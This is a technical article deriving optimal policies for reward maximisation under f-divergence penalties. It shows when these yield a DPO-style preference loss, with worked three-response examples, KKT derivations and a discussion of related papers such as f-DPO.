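# Closed-form optimal policies under f-divergence penalties, and when they yield a DPO-style loss

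## Penalised reward maximisation, f-divergences and DPO

Developers often tune language models on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled by which one a person or another model judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use this data to train a reward model to give preferred responses higher scores. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it close to the model it started from. The standard penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

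Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single stage is enough under this penalty. The optimal policy has an explicit formula, and rearranging it gives a loss that developers can compute from preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, spread quickly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it. Lambert adds that DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in comparisons, but that developers keep using it because it is simple.

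Reverse KL is one of the f-divergences, and there are reasons to try others. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that tuning under reverse KL narrows the range of responses a model gives. The choice of divergence also affects theoretical guarantees. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) derives upper bounds on regret (the shortfall that builds up while a system is learning) that are tighter for a mixture of reverse KL and chi-squared than for reverse KL alone, and looser for forward KL. Changing the divergence also changes the formula for the best policy, and the rearrangement behind DPO may then fail.

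### The penalised problem

A language model is a policy π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The reference policy π_ref is the fixed starting model, usually one that has already learned from example responses. Each response has a reward r(x, y). For one prompt, the problem is to choose π so as to maximise

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β D_f(π, π_ref),

where the sum runs over all responses, the probabilities π(y|x) must sum to one, and none may be negative. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the divergence from the reference policy, multiplied by a positive number β that sets the price of moving away. Since everything below concerns a single prompt, x can mostly be left out.

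A reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty stops the policy from drifting away from such responses. The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards (0, 1, 2). If the policy stays at the reference, the expected reward is 0.7 and the penalty is zero. If the policy always answers y₃, the reward rises to 2, but y₃ is now five times as likely as under the reference, so the reverse KL divergence is log 5, or about 1.609. With β = 1, the reward minus the penalty is then 0.391, which is lower than the 0.7 from staying at the reference. The best policy lies between these two.

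### f-divergences and their generators

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the probability ratio u = π(y)/π_ref(y), which measures how much more or less likely the policy makes a response than the reference does. The definition is

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y)).

The function f, called the generator, must be convex, strictly so around u = 1, and must satisfy f(1) = 0. The divergence is then never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The definition also assumes that π_ref gives every response positive probability, as a standard language model does. Where the policy gives a response zero probability, f(0) means the limit of f(u) as u falls to zero.

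The table gives the generators that Wang and colleagues list, with their derivatives. The last two columns follow from differentiating once more.

| Divergence | Generator f(u) | f'(u) | f''(1) | Factor that makes f''(1) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref) | u log u | log u + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π) | −log u | −1/u | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 1/2 | 2 |
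| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α)/(α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | 2 | 1/2 |
| Total variation | ½ abs(u − 1) | −½ below 1, +½ above 1 | none | none |

The alpha family approaches reverse KL as α goes to 0 and forward KL as α goes to 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence here is the sum of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their average. Many definitions halve this sum, which changes the factor in the last column to 4.

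Different generators can give the same f-divergence. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, point out that adding c(u − 1) to f, for any constant c, leaves the divergence unchanged. The extra term contributes c Σ π_ref(y)(u(y) − 1) = c Σ (π(y) − π_ref(y)), which is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The addition does raise f'(u) by c everywhere. The "+ 1" in the derivative for reverse KL is a constant of this kind, and it cancels in any difference between two values of f'.

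Doubling f, by contrast, doubles the penalty, so comparing two divergences at the same β is fair only if their generators share a scale. The usual choice is f''(1) = 1. According to *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020), D_f is approximately f''(1) times the KL divergence when two distributions are close, so generators with f''(1) = 1 impose nearly the same penalty on a small departure from the reference. *On power chi expansions of f-divergences* (2019) also uses this scale, and sets f'(1) = 0 to remove the freedom in c.

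In the three-response example, moving one percentage point of probability from y₁ to y₃ gives the policy (0.49, 0.30, 0.21). Reverse KL is then about 0.00035, forward KL about 0.00034, Jensen–Shannon (with the generator in the table) 0.00017, and chi-squared 0.00070. The factors in the last column bring these four to roughly the same value. Total variation is 0.01. No constant factor can make it match the others, because its generator has a corner at u = 1. Halving the move therefore halves total variation, while the other divergences fall to about a quarter.

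Wang and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every divergence when they trained a model to write positive film reviews. On the common scale, their Jensen–Shannon runs had half the penalty of their KL runs, at least near the reference. Further away, the divergences also differ in shape, which no choice of scale can correct.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Preference data contains choices, while the penalised problem needs rewards. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

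P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Put differently, the log-odds of the preference equal the reward gap, the difference in reward between the two responses. In the example, a judge prefers y₂ to y₁ with probability σ(1), about 0.731, and y₃ to y₁ with probability σ(2), about 0.881. One way to picture such a judge, as Wang and colleagues explain, is as someone who sees each reward with some random error (from a Gumbel distribution) and picks whichever looks larger.

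The preference model depends only on differences between rewards. Rewards of (5, 6, 7) produce the same choices as (0, 1, 2), so preference data cannot determine the absolute level, however much is collected. The level is not needed to find the best policy, because adding a constant k to every reward for a prompt adds k to every policy's expected reward on that prompt and leaves the best policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts for the KL-penalised problem, but the second argument does not use KL and holds for any f-divergence.

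Ordinary RLHF trains the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over preference pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. DPO keeps this loss but replaces the rewards with an expression in the policy's probabilities.

### Deriving DPO under reverse KL

With the reverse KL penalty, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

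Take −β outside the sum and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β). The two logarithms then combine:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator looks like a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) be its sum, and divide by it to define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

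The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. The policy π* given by the exponential formula is therefore the unique optimum, and the maximum value is β log Z.

On its own, the formula is of limited use. Z is a sum over every possible response, and for text that sum is far too long to compute; even estimating it is expensive. DPO avoids the problem by reading the formula in the other direction. Divide by π_ref(y), take logarithms and solve for the reward:

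r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The reward now consists of a part that depends on the response and a part, β log Z, that is the same for every response to the prompt. Subtract the reward of y_l from that of y_w and the shared part disappears:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing more than this gap. Replace π* with the policy under training, π_θ, and the reward model's loss becomes the DPO loss for one pair:

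−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

Training minimises the average of this loss over the data set. At the start π_θ equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2. Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. Pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly get more weight.

The example confirms the algebra. With β = 1, Z = 0.5 + 0.3e + 0.2e² ≈ 2.793, and log Z ≈ 1.027.

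| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × exp(reward) | π* | u = π*/π_ref | log u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.358 | −1.027 |
| y₂ | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | 0.973 | −0.027 |
| y₃ | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 2.645 | 0.973 |

The optimal policy is about (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Its expected reward is 1.350 and its penalty is 0.323. The difference is 1.027, which equals log Z, as the derivation requires. The two policies are enough to recover the reward gaps, since log u in the last column rises by 1 from y₁ to y₂ and by 1 again from y₂ to y₃. Each value of log u is lower than the corresponding reward by log Z = 1.027, which cancels when we take differences. y₂ loses a little probability even though its reward is above the reference average of 0.7, because y₃ gains so much.

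The cancellation depends on the logarithm, which turns multiplication of the probabilities by Z into the addition of a constant. The f-DPO loss of Wang and colleagues replaces log u with f'(u), and a general f' does not turn products into sums, so any justification for that loss has to handle normalisation differently.

### Penalising with an f-divergence and fitting with one

Several methods with similar names use f-divergences for another purpose. In f-DPO the divergence is the penalty, so changing f changes the optimal policy. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, instead fix a target distribution and minimise an f-divergence between the policy and that target, a method they call f-DPG. If the model is flexible enough to match the target, every divergence has the same optimum, and f affects only how training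 proceeds. For a less flexible model, f also affects how the policy approximates the target. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, apply the same idea with DPO's optimal policy as the target. They call −log u the generator of reverse KL, the opposite of the convention here, and this generator turns their loss into DPO. DPO thus corresponds to u log u when the divergence is a penalty and to −log u when it measures the fit to the target. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, keep DPO's penalty and target but change the loss. Their Bregman preference optimization replaces the logistic loss with a family of losses that match the policy's odds to the odds in the preference data, and they prove that each has DPO's optimum if the model is flexible enough. In the three-response example the optimum would still be (0.179,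 0.292, 0.529), whereas under f-DPO with a different divergence it generally would not. Kim and colleagues mark f-DPO as failing to preserve optimality, but they mean the optimum under the reverse KL penalty, which f-DPO with another divergence is not designed to reach.

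## The optimal policy for a general f-divergence

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for the optimum of a problem with constraints, give one formula for the optimal policy for every differentiable, strictly convex f. The rewriting that gave the optimal policy under reverse KL does not work for other generators.

### The KKT conditions

The method attaches a multiplier to every constraint of the penalised problem: the normalising multiplier λ to the sum of the probabilities, and a zero-probability multiplier ν(y) to the lower limit of zero on each one. Adding these terms to the objective gives the Lagrangian:

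L = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ(Σ π(y) − 1) + Σ ν(y) π(y).

A policy meets the KKT conditions if some choice of multipliers makes all of the following true:

- Stationarity: the derivative of L with respect to each π(y) is zero. The derivative of π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is just f'(u(y)), because the factor π_ref(y) cancels, so the condition reads r(y) − β f'(u(y)) − λ + ν(y) = 0.
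- Primal feasibility: the policy obeys the original constraints.
- Dual feasibility: ν(y) ≥ 0 for every response.
- Complementary slackness: ν(y) π(y) = 0, so ν(y) can differ from zero only where the policy gives the response no probability.

Because the expected reward is linear in the policy and the penalty is convex, any policy that meets the four conditions is a global optimum.

The expression r(y) − β f'(u(y)) is the marginal value of probability on y, the rate at which reward minus penalty rises as y becomes more likely. At the optimum, every response with positive probability has the same marginal value, λ. If two of them differed, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would improve the policy. A response with zero probability may have a marginal value below λ, and ν(y) is the difference.

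### The general solution

Suppose first that the policy gives y positive probability. Then ν(y) = 0 and stationarity becomes f'(u(y)) = (r(y) − λ)/β. The derivative of a strictly convex function is strictly increasing, so f' has an inverse, and applying it gives u(y). Now suppose that the policy gives y zero probability. Stationarity then gives ν(y) = λ − r(y) + β f'(0), where f'(0) stands for the boundary slope, and ν(y) can be non-negative only if (r(y) − λ)/β is at or below that slope. The two cases combine into

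π*(y) = π_ref(y) ψ((r(y) − λ)/β),

where ψ(s) is the inverse of f' at s when s is above the boundary slope, and zero otherwise. If the boundary slope is −∞, the second case never arises and every response keeps some probability.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) states this result in full. The paper maximises one group's reward while guaranteeing another group a minimum, so its r is a weighted sum of two rewards, but the proof works for any reward. It assumes a finite set of responses, all with positive reference probability (a later section covers infinite sets, which need more care). The generator must be strictly convex, lower semicontinuous at zero, and continuously differentiable for u > 0, with f(1) = 0. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy is unique and has the form above, and exactly one value of λ makes its probabilities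 sum to one. If f' approaches a finite upper limit as u grows, λ must also exceed the highest reward minus β times that limit, because the inverse of f' is undefined at or above the limit.

The proof has three steps. First, an optimal policy exists because the set of policies is closed and bounded, and strict convexity makes it unique. Second, for a fixed λ, the problem splits into a separate maximisation of ((r(y) − λ)/β) u − f(u) over u ≥ 0 for each response y, and the solution is u = ψ((r(y) − λ)/β). Third, as λ rises from the lower end of its range, the total probability Σ π_ref(y) ψ((r(y) − λ)/β) falls continuously from infinity towards zero, so it equals 1 at exactly one value of λ.

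The table shows the formula applied to the generators introduced earlier. Total variation is missing because its derivative takes only two values and so has no inverse.

| Divergence | Optimal ratio u(y) | Restriction on λ |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp((r − λ)/β − 1) | none |
| Forward KL | β/(λ − r) | above the highest reward |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(2 exp(−(r − λ)/β) − 1) | above the highest reward minus β log 2 |
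| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | (1 − α(r − λ)/β)^(−1/α) | above the highest reward minus β/α |
| Pearson chi-squared | 1 + (r − λ)/(2β), or 0 if this is negative | none |

The scale of the generator matters when comparing these entries with published ones. For Jensen–Shannon, halving f doubles the argument of the exponential. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin et al., 2026) lists the unhalved generator next to the formula for the halved one.

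Published versions also differ in how they treat responses with zero probability. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* omits the clipping at zero, which is correct because the paper covers only generators whose derivative does not exist at u = 0. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, also use the unclipped formula for Pearson chi-squared, but there it holds only when every response has positive probability.

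*GeMPO* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the clipped formula but drops the constraint that causes the clipping. Ma and colleagues train diffusion models, which generate actions or sequences by gradually removing noise, and use ψ to weight training samples. Without the constraint, some weights become negative and push the model away from poor samples. They prove that the resulting target's expected value is at least that of the old policy, even though the target is no longer a true probability distribution. A language model's probabilities cannot be negative, so the constraint is still needed here.

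### Forward KL and the search for λ

With forward KL, as Zhang and Ba point out, the objective splits into the expected reward plus β Σ π_ref(y) log π(y), apart from a constant. The second part is an imitation term: it rewards the policy for giving high probability to responses that the reference policy would produce. It falls to minus infinity if any response loses all its probability, so ν(y) is always zero. Stationarity becomes r(y) + β/u(y) = λ, which gives

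π*(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)).

Take the running example, with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1. The probabilities sum to one when

0.5/λ + 0.3/(λ − 1) + 0.2/(λ − 2) = 1.

Multiplying out gives the cubic λ³ − 4λ² + 4.3λ − 1 = 0, which has roots at about 0.320, 1.326 and 2.353. Only the largest exceeds the highest reward. The root at 1.326 also makes the terms sum to one, but it gives (0.377, 0.920, −0.297), which is not a valid policy because one entry is negative. With λ ≈ 2.353, the optimal policy is about (0.212, 0.222, 0.566).

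| Response | Reward | u = 1/(λ − r) | Marginal value r + 1/u | Forward KL optimum | Reverse KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0 | 0.425 | 2.353 | 0.212 | 0.179 |
| y₂ | 1 | 0.739 | 2.353 | 0.222 | 0.292 |
| y₃ | 2 | 2.829 | 2.353 | 0.566 | 0.529 |

At the reference policy, where every u is 1, the marginal values are 1, 2 and 3, so shifting some probability from y₁ towards y₃ increases the objective. The marginal values are equal at the optimum, as the KKT conditions require. The expected reward is 1.353 and the penalty is 0.311.

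Forward KL gives the best and worst responses more probability than reverse KL does, and the middle one less. The difference for the worst response grows as its reward falls, because u shrinks in proportion to 1/(λ − r) under forward KL and exponentially under reverse KL. If the reward of y₁ drops from 0 to −10, forward KL still gives it about 4% of the probability, while reverse KL gives it about 0.001%.

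A cubic has a solution formula, but the equation's degree equals the number of distinct rewards, so a numerical search is more practical for a prompt with thousands of candidate responses. Labbi and colleagues use bisection, which works for any generator in their framework because the total probability always falls as λ rises. In the example, λ must lie between 2.2 and 3. The lower bound holds because y₃ cannot have a probability above one. The upper bound holds because λ equals the policy's expected reward plus β, as shown by multiplying the forward KL formula by λ − r(y) and summing over responses.

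The midpoint, 2.6, gives a total probability of 0.713, which is too low, so λ must be smaller. A λ of 2.4 gives 0.923, 2.3 gives 1.115 and 2.35 gives 1.006. Each trial halves the interval, so twenty trials determine λ to within a millionth.

The same search can be set up as a minimisation. Let f*(s) be the largest value of su − f(u) over u ≥ 0, known as the convex conjugate of f. The function

G(λ) = λ + β Σ π_ref(y) f*((r(y) − λ)/β)

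is convex, and its derivative is one minus the total probability at λ. Its lowest point is therefore at the correct λ, and its value there is the best achievable reward minus penalty. In the example this is 1.043, the same as 1.353 − 0.311 before rounding. A problem with one unknown per response has become a problem with a single unknown.

The optimal policy is therefore closed-form only in a limited sense. Its shape is explicit, but it contains a number λ for each prompt that usually has no explicit formula. Exceptions include reverse KL, where λ = β(log Z − 1), and Pearson chi-squared, where λ is the average reward of the reference policy as long as the optimal policy doesn't reduce any response to zero probability.

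Even an explicit formula would help little for a language model, because computing λ, like computing Z, requires a sum over all possible responses. A DPO-style loss has to avoid computing λ, which it can do only if λ cancels between two responses.

### Why λ rarely becomes a factor 1/Z

The familiar formula for reverse KL has a factor 1/Z in front, while the general formula has λ inside ψ. It is tempting to generalise the familiar one directly, and Wang and colleagues do so at first. From the Lagrangian they write the optimal policy as

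π*(y) = π_ref(y) (f')⁻¹(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β f'(Z u(y)), and they observe that Z does not cancel in the Bradley–Terry model except under reverse KL. They then introduce what they describe as a rewritten form, with λ and the zero-probability multiplier inside the inverse.

The two forms are not equivalent. For forward KL the inverse of f' at s is −1/s, so in the running example the first form requires dividing by zero for y₁ and gives negative values for the other two. Subtracting a constant from the rewards does not change the optimal policy, but it does change the first form's result. Subtracting 3 makes the rewards (−3, −2, −1), and the first form produces (0.323, 0.290, 0.387). Subtracting 4 produces (0.385, 0.308, 0.308), in which y₃ is no more likely than y₂ despite its higher reward. The first form gives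 the optimal policy only when the constant is λ, about 2.353, in which case Z equals one.

This dependence on the level of the rewards also shows which generators do allow a factor 1/Z. Suppose that the first form held for every set of rewards. For two responses with rewards r₁ and r₂, Z would cancel from the ratio of their u values, leaving ψ(r₁/β)/ψ(r₂/β). Now add k to every reward. The optimal policy stays the same, so

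ψ((r₁ + k)/β) / ψ((r₂ + k)/β)

must not depend on k. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to k shows that log ψ has the same slope at both points. Since r₁ and r₂ were arbitrary, the slope is a constant, a, and ψ(s) = A exp(as) for some positive A. Inverting gives f'(u) = (log u − log A)/a, and integrating with f(1) = 0 gives

f(u) = (1/a) u log u + c(u − 1).

The second term does not affect the divergence, and the first is reverse KL times 1/a. Reverse KL, up to scale, is therefore the only f-divergence with a differentiable ψ for which λ can be factored out.

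The slip does not affect Wang and colleagues' main result, a theorem that the reward equals β f'(u(y)) plus a constant for certain generators. The theorem follows from stationarity with ν(y) = 0, and so from the version with λ. The derivation through Z makes the problem look harder than it is, because Z complicates the reward expression for other divergences, whereas λ is just an additive term.

### The same optimum from reverse KL with different rewards

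If every response has positive probability under the f-penalised optimum, reverse KL can produce the same policy from different rewards. Under reverse KL, any policy with positive probabilities is optimal for the reward β log u(y) plus a constant. Zhang and Ba insert the general solution for u(y) and obtain the equivalent reward

r̃(y) = β log (f')⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β) + constant.

More generally, to move from a penalty with generator f₁ to one with generator f₂, the reward has to change from r₁ to

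r₂ = β f₂'((f₁')⁻¹((r₁ − λ₁)/β)) + λ₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the normalising multipliers of the two problems. If the first optimum drops a response altogether, the conversion to reverse KL fails, because the logarithm of zero is not a finite reward.

The table below adapts Zhang and Ba's equivalent rewards for several divergences to the generators used here. The last column follows from the derivative of r̃ with respect to r at fixed λ, which is 1/(u f''(u)).

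| Original penalty | Equivalent reverse KL reward, up to a constant | Slope of r̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | r | 1 |
| Forward KL | −β log(λ − r) | u |
| Jensen–Shannon | −β log(2 exp(−(r − λ)/β) − 1) | 1 + u |
| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | −(β/α) log(1 − α(r − λ)/β) | u^α |
| Pearson chi-squared, nothing dropped | β log(1 + (r − λ)/(2β)) | 1/(2u) |

Under forward KL, the slope is above one where the policy has raised a response's probability and below one where it has lowered it. Forward KL therefore acts like reverse KL with larger reward differences among good responses and smaller ones among poor responses. In the running example, the equivalent rewards are (0, 0.553, 1.896), so the gap of 1 between y₁ and y₂ shrinks to 0.553, and the gap of 1 between y₂ and y₃ grows to 1.343. Reproducing the reverse KL policy for (0, 1, 2) under forward KL requires rewards of (0, 1.766, 2.415). Pearson chi-squared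 shrinks the differences among good responses, since its slope falls as u rises.

The slope also helps explain the regret bound in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, mentioned earlier. The bound contains a constant equal to the largest slope, 1/(u f''(u)), over the rewards under consideration. A large slope means that a small error in the reward can cause a large proportional change in the policy. The constant is 1 for reverse KL. For forward KL it is the largest u, which can be far above 1. For the sum of reverse KL and chi-squared, the slope is 1/(1 + 2u), so the constant is at most 1.

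The transformation is difficult to use for reshaping rewards because it contains λ, which depends on the reference policy and on every reward for the prompt. Suppose the reward of y₃ in the example rises from 2 to 3 while the other two stay the same. Under forward KL, λ rises to about 3.279 and the policy becomes (0.152, 0.132, 0.716). The equivalent gap between y₁ and y₂ falls from 0.553 to 0.364, although neither of their rewards changed, and y₂ goes from slightly more likely than y₁ to less likely. Under reverse KL, the odds between y₁ and y₂ would not have changed, since they depend only on the reference probabilities and rewards of those two responses. Reproducing another divergence through reverse KL would therefore require computing λ and then a new reward function for each prompt.

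### Earlier forms of the solution

The formula is older than DPO. For the reverse KL case, Zhang and Ba cite reinforcement learning papers going back to Peters and colleagues in 2010. Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, extended the approach by using f-divergences to limit how far a policy may move in one update. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* cites their work for the flexible trade-off that alpha divergences offer between exploring new actions and exploiting known ones.

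The forward KL solution appeared in work on game-playing systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, chooses moves by combining a neural network with a tree search that visits promising moves more often. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), Grill and colleagues showed that the share of visits each move receives approximates the solution of a regularised policy optimisation problem, in which the move's estimated value serves as the reward. Zhang and Ba note that this paper contains a result similar to their forward KL formula.

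In multi-step decision problems, the formula applies at each state, with an action's long-run value replacing its immediate reward. Labbi and colleagues credit this extension to 2019 work by Geist and colleagues.

Roulet and colleagues (2025) built supervised classification losses on the same maximisation problem, with a classifier's scores in place of the rewards and a reference distribution over the classes in place of π_ref. *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2026) applies these losses to biometric verification. The KL version gives the ordinary softmax and cross-entropy loss. Members of the alpha family with a finite boundary slope can give some classes a probability of exactly zero, through the clipping in the general solution.

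Labbi and colleagues bring the construction back to reinforcement learning under the name f-softargmax. Their policy stores a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities by solving the f-penalised problem instead of using the standard softmax. They exclude generators with a finite boundary slope, because the resulting zero probabilities make the conversion non-smooth. When the penalty uses the same generator as the conversion, the optimal scores in a one-step problem are the rewards divided by β, plus any constant.

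## When the normalising constant cancels

To see whether λ cancels between two responses, take the stationarity conditions for the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l, and subtract one from the other:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β[f'(u_w) − f'(u_l)] − [ν(y_w) − ν(y_l)],

where u_w and u_l are the two probability ratios. λ has gone, and no property of f was needed to remove it, because λ enters every condition for the prompt as the same added term. The obstacle is the difference between the two zero-probability multipliers. By complementary slackness, both are zero if the optimal policy keeps both responses, and then

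r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β[f'(u_w) − f'(u_l)].

The right-hand side depends only on the probabilities of the two responses. The identity for the reward gap can fail if the policy gives one of them zero probability.

One example is the generator f(u) = (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2), whose divergence is twice the KL divergence of the average of the two policies from the reference. Its derivative, log((u + 1)/2) + 1, resembles that of reverse KL, but at u = 0 it equals 1 − log 2, about 0.307, instead of tending to minus infinity. In the running example with β = 1, λ is about 0.118 and the optimum is as follows.

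| Response | Reward | π* | u | f'(u) | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.307 | 0.425 |
| y₂ | 1 | 0.233 | 0.778 | 0.882 | 0 |
| y₃ | 2 | 0.767 | 3.833 | 1.882 | 0 |

Between y₂ and y₃, f' rises by exactly 1, the true reward gap. The reward gap between y₁ and y₂ is also 1, but f' rises by only 0.575, and the remaining 0.425 is ν(y₁). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers y₂ to y₁ with probability 0.731, while the identity would give 0.640. No formula can recover this gap from the optimal policy alone, because the policy would be the same if the reward of y₁ fell to −10.

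### Wang and colleagues' theorem and the f-DPO loss

Wang and colleagues give conditions meant to rule this out. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the reference policy gives every response positive probability, that f' has an inverse, and that zero is not in the domain of f'. Under these assumptions, a reward and its optimal policy satisfy

r(x, y) = β f'(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + constant,

where the constant may differ between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt.

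The proof starts from the KKT conditions. Solving the stationarity condition for the reward gives r(y) = β f'(u(y)) + λ − ν(y). Because f' is undefined at zero, Wang and colleagues conclude from complementary slackness that ν(y) = 0 for every response, which leaves λ as the constant.

They then put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, where the constant cancels, and replace π* with the policy under training. The result is the f-DPO loss, here for one preference pair:

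−log σ(β f'(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β f'(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

For reverse KL this is the DPO loss, and other generators change only the function applied to each ratio.

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β σ(−m) [u_w f''(u_w) ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − u_l f''(u_l) ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)],

where m is the difference inside σ. Under reverse KL, u f''(u) is always 1, so the two log-probabilities get equal weight. At the start of training every ratio is 1 and m is zero, so all generators with f''(1) = 1 produce the same first gradient. They diverge only once the ratios have moved.

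### What the condition at zero has to mean

One step in the proof needs more support. If f' is undefined at zero, a response with zero probability cannot satisfy the stationarity condition. But the KKT conditions are a reliable test only where the objective is differentiable, so an optimum could still give a response zero probability without satisfying them. To rule this out, we need to know how f' behaves near zero.

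The condition that zero lie outside the domain of f' is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues define generators only on the positive numbers, so on a strict reading every generator meets it. Their table nevertheless marks chi-squared as failing, presumably because the formula 2(u − 1) has a value at u = 0. Checking whether the formula is defined at zero can also give the wrong answer. For example, f'(u) = exp(−1/u) is strictly increasing, and therefore invertible, and its formula is undefined at zero. Yet its value tends to 0 as u falls to zero, so an optimal policy under this penalty can give some responses zero probability.

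The condition is sound if it refers to the one-sided derivative at zero. For a convex f, f'(u) approaches either a finite limit or minus infinity as u falls to zero. A finite limit gives f a one-sided derivative at zero, so the condition requires the limit to be minus infinity. All readings of the condition except the strict one give the same result for the generators in Wang and colleagues' table, which may be why the original wording has persisted. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* still uses it for its own closed-form policy.

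A boundary slope of minus infinity gives every response positive probability, because the marginal value r(y) − β f'(u(y)) grows without limit as u(y) falls to zero. However low a response's reward, the first small amount of probability placed on it adds more to the objective than the same amount placed on any other response.

The total penalty for dropping a response is infinite under forward KL but still finite under reverse KL, because u log u tends to zero as u does. Even under reverse KL, dropping a response is never optimal, because restoring a small enough amount of its probability always increases the objective.

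### The exact characterisation

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) work out exactly which generators f yield a DPO-style loss. They call f DPO-inducing if putting any optimal policy of the penalised problem into the Bradley–Terry model gives the f-DPO loss. They call it interior-inducing if, for all rewards, reference policies and β > 0, every optimal policy gives every response positive probability.

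They first prove that the two properties are equivalent. If an optimal policy gives both responses in a pair positive probability, their marginal values are equal, which gives the gap identity. If it gives a response zero probability, that response's reward gaps cannot be written in terms of the policy's probabilities, as with y₁ above.

Theorem 1 then characterises these generators. It assumes that f is continuous from zero upwards and continuously differentiable for u > 0, and it has two cases:

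- If f(0) is infinite, f is DPO-inducing.
- If f(0) is finite, f is DPO-inducing if and only if the ratio (f(t) − f(0))/t has no lower bound near zero. Formally, for every number M and every a > 0, some t between 0 and a makes the ratio smaller than M.

The ratio is the average slope of f between 0 and t, so it has the same limit at zero as f' whenever f' has one. Corollary 1 gives a condition that is easier to check. Under the same assumptions, and provided that f'(u) approaches a limit (finite or infinite) as u falls to zero, f is DPO-inducing if and only if that limit is minus infinity. This agrees with the first case of the theorem, because f can tend to infinity at zero only if f' tends to minus infinity there.

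For a convex generator the limit always exists, so the corollary is enough. The theorem matters for functions whose slope oscillates. With f(u) = √u sin(π/u), f' has no limit at zero, but the average slope between 0 and t, sin(π/t)/√t, takes arbitrarily large negative values, so f is DPO-inducing. With f(u) = u sin(π/u), f' itself takes arbitrarily large negative values near zero, but the average slope is sin(π/t), which never falls below −1, so f is not DPO-inducing. Neither function would make a sensible penalty, but together they show that the average slope, rather than the slope at a point, determines whether f is DPO-inducing.

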